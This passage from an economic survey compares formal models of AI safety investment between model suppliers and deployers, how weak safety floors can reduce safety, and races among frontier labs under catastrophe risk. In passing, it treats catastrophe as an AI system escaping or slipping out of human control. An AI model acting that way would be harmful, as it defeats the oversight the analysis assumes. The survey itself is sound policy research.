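| Effective safety data per product (N) | 72.3 | 59.4 |
| N that maximizes industry profit | 51.1 | 32.5 |
| N that maximizes market welfare | 76.7 | 58.6 |
| Supplier's data points (n) | 100 | 400 |
| n that would be best for the industry | 400 | 1,600 |
| Supplier's contribution to N | 10 | 20 |
| Each deployer's own contribution | 62.3 | 39.4 |

Deployers provide more safety than would maximize industry profit because safety helps them take customers from each other. If one of four deployers cuts its cost by 0.001 per unit, it gains about 261 in profit and ignores the loss of about 131 that its three competitors bear between them. Market welfare is industry profit plus customers' gains from lower prices, so with four deployers it is highest with slightly more safety than the market provides.

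With eight deployers instead of four, each sells about 145,000 units, down from 229,000. The same cut of 0.001 now brings in only 176, so the target falls from 72 to 59. Of that gain, 70 percent comes at competitors' expense, up from 50 percent, so the gap between the deployers' choice and the industry's best level widens even as safety falls. Doubling the number of deployers therefore makes each product less safe. Tsoy's conclusion that competition between deployers generally leads to more safety investment is true only relative to what the industry would choose together. Avoidable accident costs rise by 22 percent per unit and, because total sales rise by 27 percent, by 55 percent overall.

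Making the products more alike has a weaker effect. With four deployers, N falls from about 84 when γ is 0.1 to about 70 when γ is 0.78, then rises slightly.

The supplier stops at 100 data points, where its fees from one more point would just cover the cost of 0.1. That point would replace 0.05 of a point for each of the four deployers, saving them 0.2 in total, and the supplier would collect half of this in fees. Going on to 400 points would cost the supplier another 30 and save the deployers 40, so they could pay it to continue and still save money. But each deployer negotiates alone, and its competitors would get most of the benefit of its payment. With eight deployers, each point saves twice as much in total. Because the supplier's data have diminishing returns, it then stops at four times as many points.

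In this example, the supplier's underinvestment wastes money but does not reduce safety, because deployers make up the shortfall. N is 72.3 whether the supplier collects 100 points or 400. The supplier determines the level of safety only when its contribution alone exceeds the deployers' target. That takes 18 deployers here, and N is then about 44.

Suppliers usually charge deployers by the amount of text, which raises the cost of each extra sale and makes a deployer less competitive. Each unit of revenue for the supplier then costs the deployer about 1.14 units, leaving less to gain from a deal. With four deployers, the supplier would collect 77 data points under such fees instead of 100. Tsoy therefore finds that charging by subscription instead increases both the supplier's profit and its safety investment.

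*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models a supplier with two competing deployers and reaches a compatible result about quality in general. Lower prices leave a deployer with less to gain from fine-tuning, so it fine-tunes less. Policies that promote price competition benefit consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Policies that promote competition on quality, such as action against misleading claims about what a product can do, always benefit them. If safety behaves like other kinds of quality, the number of deployers matters less than whether their customers can tell which product is safer.

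### What a single owner would do

Vertical integration would make safety work cost less, but each product would be less safe. If the supplier owned all four deployers and coordinated their safety spending, but left them to compete on sales, it would aim for an N of 51 rather than 72. If it also coordinated their sales, it would aim for about 57, because each product would earn a larger margin. In either case it would collect 400 data points itself, since it would no longer have to share the savings.

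This is the opposite of the earlier result on double marginalization, in which an integrated company had twice as much reason to pay for a safeguard. Here, flat subscriptions have already removed the second markup, and integration instead removes competition between deployers. Tsoy's model does not cover buying one deployer out of many, which would have a different effect from buying all of them.

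### Rival suppliers and open-weight models

In an appendix to the paper, Tsoy considers the case of several suppliers. Each deployer first pairs with one supplier, then bargains knowing that it could switch to another. The option to switch lowers the deployer's fees but does not change how much another data point is worth, so safety investment stays the same. Tsoy infers that the analysis should not depend much on the number of suppliers.

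This result seems too strong. The supplier's investment rises with m because all the deployers share its data. If eight deployers were split equally between two suppliers, each supplier would have four customers, and the same calculation would give 100 data points each instead of 400. The deployers would make up the difference, so N would stay at 59, but they would pay more. When suppliers provide most of the safety, splitting the market could also lower safety.

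The result also depends on switching suppliers being difficult. Tsoy notes that suppliers would otherwise compete on price until they earned nothing from their customers and left the market, leaving a single supplier again. Switching could be difficult because a deployer has spent money on software built around one model, or because a rival supplier lacks spare computing capacity.

Even the threat of a new supplier entering can eliminate most of an existing supplier's profit. Suppose an entrant would collect as much safety data as the existing supplier but would have to recover the full cost from the first deployer it won. In the four-deployer example, the existing supplier would then keep a profit of about 10, however much its model saved the deployers. It would earn this profit only because it can spread the cost of its data over several customers.

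Open-weight models also give deployers a better alternative and so reduce fees. Deployers that switch to one lose the supplier's shared contribution and must do all the safety training themselves. In the example they would still reach 72, but each would need to add about nine more data points. The loss is greater when the supplier's work costs less. If a data point cost the supplier 0.01 instead of 0.1, the supplier would bring N to about 81 without any help, and a switch to open weights would lower N to 72. These figures assume that the open-weight model has only baseline safety training. If its developer did more safety training before release, deployers would have less to do.

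Suppliers also choose how open to make their models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a supplier that sets its fee and its degree of openness knowing that a competitor will arrive later. More openness makes the supplier's model cheaper to adapt, which encourages the deployer to invest in it now. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adds a regulator that exempts "open-source" models from some duties, as the EU's AI Act does. It finds that how open a model must be to qualify for the exemption can significantly change how a supplier releases it. An exemption could therefore push a supplier toward the arrangement in which deployers do all the safety training.

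### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption is that the two kinds of safety data add up, so a deployer can replace, at a constant price, anything the supplier leaves out. This may be roughly true of rude replies or bad advice about cancellations. It is much less plausible for a hidden flaw in the underlying model, which a deployer may be unable to find, let alone repair. If some safety work is possible only at the supplier's stage, the supplier's underinvestment makes products less safe as well as more expensive.

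Tsoy also assumes that deployers pay for accidents. *Market welfare* in the table leaves out any harm to customers that deployers do not compensate. If that harm were as large as the deployers' own accident costs, and better training could remove it equally well, the best N would rise from 77 to 102 with four deployers and from 59 to 80 with eight. Competing deployers would then provide too little safety in both cases. Harm to third parties would have the same effect. Deployers may therefore provide more safety than is best for the industry but still too little to protect everyone else.

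The central problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is that deployers verify the output of AI systems but bear only a fraction of the social cost when something goes wrong. They verify too little whenever that fraction is below one, and verification disappears as the fraction approaches zero. The model also includes a spillover that Tsoy leaves out. One deployer's checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge that others can use, which gives each a reason to wait for the rest. The two papers describe deployers' behavior similarly and differ mainly on how much of the damage reaches deployers. Tsoy's assumption is reasonable for a travel agency whose angry customers leave, but not for a tool that scammers use.

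Several other assumptions limit where the results apply:

- **No catastrophes.** The cost formula describes frequent, modest errors that become rarer with more data, not an event that has never happened.
- **Small effects on costs.** The formulas are approximations that hold when a model changes a deployer's costs only a little. In the four-deployer example, 1.2 must be much larger than 3(b + δ), where δ is what the model saves per unit. If δ is 0.02, the second figure is 0.12 and the approximation is good. If the model halves a deployer's costs from 0.4 to 0.2, the figure is 0.66. Deployers may then drive each other out of business, and Tsoy notes that safety investment could stick at the level that forces a competitor out, or fall to zero at a firm that leaves.
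- **Similar deployers.** This matters less. In an extension with unequal firms, each has its own target. A deployer whose accidents cost four times as much would aim for twice as much safety data if it were otherwise the same, and the supplier would respond to the combined savings of all its customers.
- **No loss of usefulness.** Extra safety data never make the model worse at its job. A supplier whose customers complain about needless refusals would have less to gain from safety training than the model implies.

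### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A second group of models starts from a different kind of contract. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) introduced a game in which the supplier and the deployer agree on how to split revenue before either invests. In one illustration, the supplier gets 80 percent of the revenue and brings the model's performance to 21. The deployer raises it to 25 and the product earns 25, of which the supplier receives 20 and the deployer 5.

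Even a supplier that could dictate the terms would often share revenue with the deployer. If improvements cost the deployer half as much as they cost the supplier, the supplier maximizes its profit by keeping two-thirds of the revenue. Keeping all of it would reduce that profit by a quarter, because the deployer would have no reason to improve anything.

Laufer and colleagues sort deployers into three groups: contributors improve the model, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers do not use it. A deployer free-rides when the model is already profitable but the first small improvement would cost more than the deployer's share of the extra revenue. A smaller share makes free-riding more likely.

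Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, apply the game to safety and add a regulator that can set a minimum safety level. In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and each unit brings in revenue of 1. Contributing x units costs either firm x². If the firms split revenue equally, each receives 0.5 for every unit of safety it adds, so each maximizes its profit by contributing 0.25. Total safety is then 0.50, and each firm's profit is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

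Now suppose that the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The firms already meet this standard, but the rule lets the supplier contribute nothing and leave the deployer to reach 0.49 alone. The supplier loses 0.005 of revenue and saves 0.0625 of cost, so its profit rises to 0.245. The deployer's profit drops to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business. Total safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

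The loss of safety can be larger. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, and the product's safety ends up exactly at the floor. A floor just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter. With a floor below 0.375, the supplier would lose more revenue than it saved, so it doesn't change its behavior.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor with this effect exists for every split in which both firms get something. The proof has four steps:

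1. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety, because the deployer has to reach it.
2. If the deployer still chooses to exceed a lower floor, the supplier faces the same choice as before and has no reason to change. Safety can therefore fall only if the deployer does exactly what the rule requires.
3. When the deployer does exactly that, the supplier's contribution no longer affects revenue. The supplier cuts it to the lowest level at which the deployer will stay in the market.
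4. If the floor is only slightly below the unregulated level, the supplier loses a tiny amount of revenue and saves a substantial amount of cost. It therefore prefers to cut.

The proof uses costs that rise with the square of the contribution. Laufer and colleagues expect it to extend to steeper costs.

Their own numerical example also has a floor of 0.49, but the firms can choose a new revenue split that maximizes their combined profit under the rule. The supplier's share rises from 50 to 87.75 percent, and the deployer is left with no profit. The supplier contributes 0.245 to safety, slightly less than before. Safety again falls by 2 percent, to 0.49, but the new contract puts most of the harm on the deployer.

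A safety floor for deployers can also reduce safety when firms invest in both safety and performance. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 such games with different floors and revenue splits, and safety fell in games where the deployer's floor was just below the unregulated level. In another example, with three deployers, a floor that applied only to deployers reduced total safety and lowered safety in two of the three markets.

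Stronger or better-placed floors work much better. The table applies several rules to the simple example, with revenue always split equally.

| Floor | Supplier contributes | Deployer contributes | Total safety | Supplier's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
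| Supplier 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Supplier 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When both firms face a safety floor, the product is twice as safe as without regulation and both firms earn more. Promises alone would not achieve this, because each firm would gain by contributing less once the other had committed, but the rule makes the promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. The explanation applies only where safety brings in revenue, so firms would not have this reason to support a rule that protected third parties at the firms' expense.

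### Why the two models disagree

A weak floor for deployers has no effect in Tsoy's model, but it does in Laufer and colleagues' model. Tsoy attributes the difference to the fact that Laufer and colleagues simplify costs and model competition and bargaining differently. Competition between deployers is probably not the reason, since either of two other differences between the models is enough to remove the effect.

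The models differ in how a deployer responds when the supplier does less. Tsoy's deployer pays a constant price for data and has a fixed target, so it makes up the whole shortfall with or without a rule, and a floor below the target never forces it to do more. In the fine-tuning game, each further improvement costs more than the last, and the deployer adds 0.25 regardless of what it receives. If the supplier withdraws, safety falls unless a rule makes the deployer fill the gap, and withdrawing is profitable only with such a rule.

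The models also differ in when the firms settle the price. In the fine-tuning game, they fix the revenue split in advance, so a supplier that contributes less keeps the same share. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the supplier has done its work, and a less safe model earns a lower fee. If the firms in the fine-tuning game instead negotiated a flat fee after the supplier's investment, and the deployer kept all the revenue from its own improvements, the deployer would choose the level of safety that was best for the two firms together, even without a safety floor. Adding a floor could only make a poor contribution from the supplier less profitable for both, so the supplier would gain nothing by cutting back.

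Real contracts have features of both. A deployer that chooses between finished models can test them first and pay less for a worse one, as in Tsoy's model. A deployer that has built its product on one supplier's model, under a long contract with fixed terms, depends on the safety work the supplier does on the next version. A weak rule is probably most dangerous in the second situation, especially if switching suppliers would be expensive.

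### Rules for suppliers and rules for deployers

In Tsoy's example, rules for the supplier and rules for deployers have different effects. With four deployers, requiring the supplier to collect 400 data points instead of 100 would save the industry 10 overall, but N would stay at 72.3 because deployers would cut back by the same amount. Products would become safer only if the requirement exceeded about 5,200 points. A minimum for deployers would raise safety as soon as it exceeded 72.3. Raising N to 80 would cost about 31 in extra data with a deployer rule and about 380 with a supplier rule. Supplier rules look much better if the supplier's data are cheaper or more relevant, or if deployers cannot do the work.

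Both kinds of rule reduce somebody's profit if they are strict enough. Deployers might then stop using the model, or the supplier might leave the market. Tsoy also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly.

Tsoy finds that moving part of the deployers' existing liability to the supplier would change only the fees, because the supplier would charge more to cover it. This result doesn't apply to judgment-proof deployers. Adding new liability would raise safety investment if training could prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the added cost would mainly shrink the market and leave less reason to invest.

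In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a rule that applies only to deployers to requiring restaurants to inspect every ingredient while placing no duties on their suppliers. Laufer adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether audits, taxes or liability would work best. Neither this model nor Tsoy's is based on data, and the size of the effects in both comes from the numbers chosen for the examples.

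A weak safety floor for deployers alone does nothing in Tsoy's model and can do harm in that of Laufer and colleagues, so there is little reason to adopt one under either model. A regulator could easily do so by accident, by setting the floor a little below what most products already achieve. In the simple example, such a floor would be between 75 and 100 percent of existing safety. Adding a floor for the supplier at the 0.25 it already contributes would be enough to bring total safety back to 0.50.

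## Formal models of rivalry among suppliers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman started the literature on AI races with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up, and the team with the best combination of skill and risk-taking wins. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the other teams stop once one succeeds. If those precautions fail, every team gets nothing. Adding teams can raise the danger, especially when risk-taking counts for more than skill. The danger can also rise when teams know their own and their rivals' skill, because they then tend to take more risk.

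Models from 2025 and 2026 include more detail about market structure. The number of suppliers has little effect on safety in Tsoy's model, where suppliers do not race. It matters a good deal in models of a race, although economists disagree about whether adding suppliers beyond two raises or lowers safety.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed people at many kinds of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

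Suppose that AGI is worth G to the winner if it is safe, and that a catastrophe costs every firm C, whoever caused it. With N equal firms and a catastrophe probability of p, the arrival of AGI is worth

(1 − p)G/N − pC

to each of them on average. Adding a firm shrinks the first term, because each is less likely to win, and does nothing to reduce the second. At some number of firms the total reaches zero. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find such a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect to lose from AGI. Dziuda's explanation, in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part. By dropping out it would give up its chance at the prize and keep most of the danger.

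An example with invented numbers has the same features. G and C are both 100, and the chance of catastrophe equals the share of the winner's resources spent on speed. The firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. If they spent all of the smaller pool on speed, AGI would take two and a half years on average.

| Firms | Catastrophe risk, small pool | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Catastrophe risk, pool ten times as large |
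|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | +63 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 23.2% | +15 | 20.8% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | −7 | 27.0% |

Here the risk equals the share of the pool that goes to speed, so both rise down each column as the same resources are split among more firms. A firm that moves a researcher from safety to speed improves its chance of winning at the other firms' expense, which a single firm cannot do because it has no rivals.

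The last column shows why extra resources, which bring the finish closer, can help or harm. With two firms, each expects to gain from the finish even though it may not win, so bringing it closer makes staying in the race more valuable and rushing less valuable. With four, each firm expects a loss from the finish, and only the winner gets anything in return for the danger. Bringing the finish closer then makes each firm more eager to win and shifts resources toward speed. With three firms, the critical number in this example, the two effects cancel.

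Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same change of sign at their cutoff. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few suppliers, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while giving the remaining ones enough resources for safety as well. The assumption of a fixed pool of resources best fits a merger or a breakup. A new entrant that brings its own chips and staff changes both the number of firms and their total resources.

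### What it takes to accept a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how large a cut in risk a supplier needs before it will take a month longer. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each supplier decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Its payoff is

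(chance that no supplier causes a catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

T is the number of months until a supplier finishes its own system, and r is the monthly discount rate. Π is the prize for commercial leadership, p is the supplier's chance of winning it, and B is what the company is worth even without the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a supplier's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much being early matters.

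Let V be the cut in total hazard if the whole industry takes one month longer. Now suppose that one of N level suppliers takes the extra month alone:

1. It causes only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so it gains V/N in safety.
2. It loses r, because its whole payoff comes a month later.
3. It loses ground in the contest. Its chance of winning falls by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Multiplying by Π and dividing by its total stake, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)Π/[N(Π + NB)].

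The delay pays only if V/N covers both losses. Multiplying through by N gives the hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

A common rule that slowed all suppliers equally would have to meet a much lower threshold. It would leave the contest between them unchanged, and together they would take the whole of V into account, so the rule would maximize their joint profit as long as V ≥ r. The table uses Gan's values, in which r is 0.25 percent, κ is 7.5 percent and Π is three times B.

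| | Nr | Contest term | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability | Months | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two suppliers | 0.50 | 4.50 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three suppliers | 0.75 | 7.50 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four suppliers | 1.00 | 9.64 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Common rule | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Five suppliers give the same result as four, because 95 percent is the most they can spend once safety has its fixed 5 percent.

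These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three suppliers would spend half their computing power on capability. The row for three suppliers is therefore an input, and the other rows are calculated from the model. The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, three suppliers would spend 8 percent on capability and the risk would be 49 percent. If the common rule could delay arrival by at most a year, it would lower the risk only to 47 percent.

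The results also depend on the starting risk. When Gan refits the model to a risk of 25 percent at full speed, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because discounting and the shared hazard are enough to push suppliers past it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though the model's starting risk should be higher because it assumes a rapid takeoff is under way.

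In the setting where the risk is 75 percent, the contest and the externality reinforce each other. Without the contest, the three suppliers would run a risk of 12 percent. With the contest, but with each supplier counting all the hazard from its own research, the risk would be 33 percent. Together they raise it to 75 percent because a supplier that counts only a third of the harm gives three times as much weight, relative to that harm, to anything it gains from speed.

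Requiring more safety work reduces risk less than one would expect, because suppliers use the added protection to go faster. If each had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent and the risk would fall to 54 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects the race to continue under the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed.

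### Whether risks add up

The rise from 53 to 81 percent depends on how an extra supplier changes the hazard. Gan's main case assumes that the industry's total hazard is fixed at any given speed, so each of four suppliers causes a quarter of it. This isolates the change in incentives, but a new company training its own frontier model might add to the total.

If each supplier instead carries a fixed hazard, the hurdle becomes

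3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB),

where the 3 comes from the three suppliers in the starting case. With the same values, it is 7.5 percent a month for two suppliers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, each supplier has slightly less reason to hurry, because a prize split among more contenders is worth less to any one of them. There are also more places where something can go wrong, and in Gan's calculations for one to five suppliers this second effect wins, so total risk still rises.

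Polborn (2025) gets the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Each player chooses how many restrictions to put on a technology. Fewer restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown point it destroys everyone, so the danger depends only on the player with the fewest restrictions. A single developer would be careful. Two rivals are the worst case, and each additional rival makes the outcome safer or leaves it unchanged.

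For a risk that rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, Polborn's formula for the probability of catastrophe is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)].

Here π is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, and α is how strongly the contest favors the more powerful technology. If π is 0.1 and α is 30, the probability is 42 percent with two players, 39 percent with three, 35 percent with four and 21 percent with ten. If α is 3 instead, it is 7 percent with two players and 3 percent with ten. These figures describe the safest equilibrium, but there is always another in which nobody holds back.

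Polborn also wrote the fixed-pool model, with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. The two models reach different results because their assumptions differ. In the 2025 model, a player that loosens its restrictions bears the full loss from its own destruction, no matter how many others are destroyed with it. Its gain shrinks as the number of players grows, because a small edge is then less likely to decide who wins. Safety also requires a player to give up only power, so splitting up the industry doesn't leave any player short of resources.

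Which model applies therefore depends on the kind of accident. If all suppliers use similar methods and some unknown level of capability is dangerous, the risk depends on the most aggressive supplier, and Polborn's model is the better guide. Leaks, sabotage and failures of control at individual companies are closer to independent risks, so each additional company adds another chance of an accident. I doubt either model fits every danger, which is a good reason to distrust a general rule about the best number of suppliers.

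Polborn's account of which supplier sets the pace is perhaps more useful than a count of suppliers. In any equilibrium without randomization, all suppliers choose the same level of restriction, and the one that most wants to win determines which levels can last. A stricter supplier would fall behind without making anybody safer. Replacing four moderately ambitious suppliers with two very ambitious ones could therefore easily increase the danger.

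### Sharing findings and slowing down alone

Gan also considers what would happen if every supplier published its capability findings at once, so that all worked from the same frontier. In that case, they would slow to the pace of the common rule without any limit on research.

If N suppliers shared a frontier, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because each supplier would receive the same fraction of the benefit from its work as it bears of the harm. When systems are separate, a supplier that works harder gets all of the time it saves but bears only 1/N of the added hazard. On a shared frontier, the same work brings the common arrival date forward by only 1/N as much, so the supplier weighs benefit against harm as the whole industry would.

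In practice, suppliers publish late and leave things out, which restores part of the contest, and foreign rivals can also read the findings. The formal model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out people who would use published findings to do harm. Publishing findings differs from publishing a model's weights, so the result has little bearing on open-weight models. The result also gives no single supplier a reason to publish first, since a company that published alone would help rivals that kept their own work secret.

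Slowing down alone has a similar weakness. If one of Gan's three suppliers slowed to the pace set by the common rule, the other two would cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

When one firm slows slightly in a nearly even race, its rivals also slow if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is less. If the prize is three times B, a single rival would slow down, two would not react, and three would speed up. The Harris School of Public Policy describes a more hopeful result from the fixed-pool model, in which one firm's credible commitment to slow down leads competitors to do the same and can leave every firm better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure from rivals. Laufer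 and colleagues offered a similar explanation, but theirs requires safety to bring in revenue, while Bueno de Mesquita's requires only fear of a shared catastrophe.

### Releasing now or waiting for a rival

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the decision of when to release a finished model as a game with two firms and two periods. A firm can release in the first period, which reveals whether its model is safe, or spend that period testing. Testing never flags a safe model as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. A firm that has released an unsafe model withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. If a firm releases first and its model is safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other firm joins later, for example because of user data or switching costs.

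Suppose a safe model earns $100 million per period in a market that the two firms would share, and an unsafe one costs $450 million in liability. Suppose also that a model has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe and that tests always show whether it is safe. Releasing now loses $10 million on average in the first period (0.8 × $100 million − 0.2 × $450 million). The firms would earn the most in total by waiting, since the second period will bring in the same total whether or not they wait.

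The first mover, however, keeps 65 percent of the market instead of 50. That lead is worth $15 million if both models are safe. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are safe is 64 percent, so the lead is worth $9.6 million in expectation. A firm whose rival waits will also wait, because releasing alone costs $10 million. If the rival releases, the two share the first-period loss, so the firm will also release, at a cost of $5 million, to secure the $9.6 million. Both waiting and both releasing are therefore stable, and fear of missing out can lead both firms to release even though they would be better off waiting.

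If the two models are so similar that they are always safe or unsafe together, the chance that both are safe rises to 80 percent and the lead is worth $12 million. Each firm now releases early whatever the other does, which is a race to the bottom. People usually worry that similar models will fail together. Choi and colleagues add that similarity also leads firms to release sooner, because a firm with a safe model probably has a rival with a safe model too, and so gains more from releasing first.

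The opposite error appears when tests are weaker. Keep the perfectly similar models, raise the chance that they are unsafe to 25 percent, and let each firm's test catch only 80 percent of unsafe models. Expected profits over the two periods, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 18.75 | 11.25 |
| Wait | 26.25 | 17.25 |

Each firm prefers to wait in both cases, because a rival's release is a free and perfect test of its own model. Both therefore wait and earn a combined 34.5, although they would have earned 37.5 if at least one had not waited.

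That is insufficient from the firms' point of view, though the public may see it differently. In this example, an early release has a 25 percent chance of causing harm. Waiting cuts this to 9 percent, since harm then requires either that both tests pass an unsafe model or that one lets it through alone. When the harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that welfare is usually highest if neither firm releases early, so free-riding on a rival may then protect people.

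They also derive a rule for liability. Measure everything relative to the firm's profit from a safe model, and let C be the benefit to consumers and D the total harm from an unsafe one. A monopolist will choose the socially best release date if its liability is

L = D/(1 + C).

If consumers gain $200 million for every $100 million of profit, the firm receives a third of the benefit and should pay a third of the harm. Full liability would make it wait too long to release its model. With two firms, the same rule aligns their joint interest with society's, but each can still gain by releasing first. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the first mover's advantage or the similarity of the models. They see a case for direct rules on release, such as those in the EU AI Act, where governments cannot do much about either.

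The formal model has only two firms, so it cannot show what a third would do. It also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI model before it does further damage, which is more realistic for a faulty product than for an AI model that has escaped control.

### When two suppliers can hold a safe pace

In the models described so far, suppliers choose only once. Companies that watch each other for years can respond to each other's choices, and the threat of a response might hold them back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximizing firms that can change how fast they develop their capabilities at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that doesn't depend on the firms. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

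Suppose that growth is continuous, and that a year at full speed raises a firm's profit by 40 percent and lowers its rival's by 30 percent. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the firms discount profits at 12 percent a year. For simplicity, suppose also that the yearly hazard is the same however far capability is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two comparisons.

If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year, compared with 5 percent if both keep to the safe pace. Racing is therefore better for both when the hazard of disaster is below 5 percent a year, and no agreement to go slower can last. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, the firms still race, even though the chance of disaster within ten years is 33 percent.

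When the hazard is above 5 percent, both firms prefer the safe pace, and they can keep to it without government intervention if each expects that a departure will start a race. A leading firm can remove the danger for a while by slowing down, but if its rival will race regardless, it gives up 20 percent a year in growth by doing so. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the hazard is above 20 percent. Between 5 and 20 percent, racing can therefore also persist, and the outcome depends on what each firm believes about the other. Above 20 percent, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

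Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5 and 10 percent, because keeping to the safe pace would mean giving up less growth.

Secrecy makes the safe pace harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh let a firm hide a new model for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm that secretly races for a year gains a lead of half a year's full-speed progress. Even after its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm earns about 16 percent more than it would in an even race. In the example, a hazard of 6 percent a year sustains the safe pace only if firms can hide their progress for no more than about 11 months. At 10 percent, the limit is four and a half years. Below 5 percent, the safe pace cannot be sustained even if firms hide nothing, and above 20 percent it can hold however long the delay.

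A firm could therefore benefit from an outside evaluator who reports on its unreleased models, provided that its rival accepts one too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms use information about each other to detect cheating and respond. Information raised the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, but their teams choose only once and use it to judge how much safety they must give up to win.

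*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, shows how much the ability to restart matters by modeling a race in which stopping is final. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to stop first.

Voluntary pacing looks possible in theory, but only if the firms agree on where the safe limit is and think that crossing it would sufficiently threaten their own profits. Losses to everyone else do not affect their decision. Fudenberg and Koh's results are also for two firms, and a third would give each firm one more rival to watch.

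### How safety demands affect entry

All these models take the number of suppliers as given, although safety demands can change it. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) compares an established company with a newcomer. The established company risks its reputation if its model is unsafe, so it has to train for safety as well as performance. The newcomer attracts less attention and can put more weight on performance. It may therefore be able to compete with far less data than the established company has.

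This runs against the prediction of Azoulay and colleagues that safety work will protect the leaders. Both can be right, since fixed testing costs burden small companies most and public scrutiny burdens famous ones most. But the kind of entry Jagadeesan and colleagues describe has a drawback. The newcomer gets in partly because it can be less safe, and if customers switch to it, stricter expectations of the leaders will have moved business to a company that does not meet them.

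### The missing customers

Across the models, a larger reward for being first makes suppliers faster or less careful wherever that reward can be varied. Competition can push suppliers into risks that they would avoid if they decided together, though weak tests and similar models can also make them wait too long. Restraint works better when it binds everyone or when rivals can see it and respond. The models do not establish that three suppliers are more dangerous than two, or ten more dangerous than three.

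The largest gap is the treatment of customers. Suppliers in Gan's baseline use 45 percent of their computing power to serve customers, but their payoff includes neither the resulting revenue nor the customers' satisfaction. Suppliers win the prize by being early, so the model cannot show a supplier winning sales through safety. The companion model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes customers who value computing capacity and model quality, but it has a single, regulated supplier and a deadline in place of rivals.

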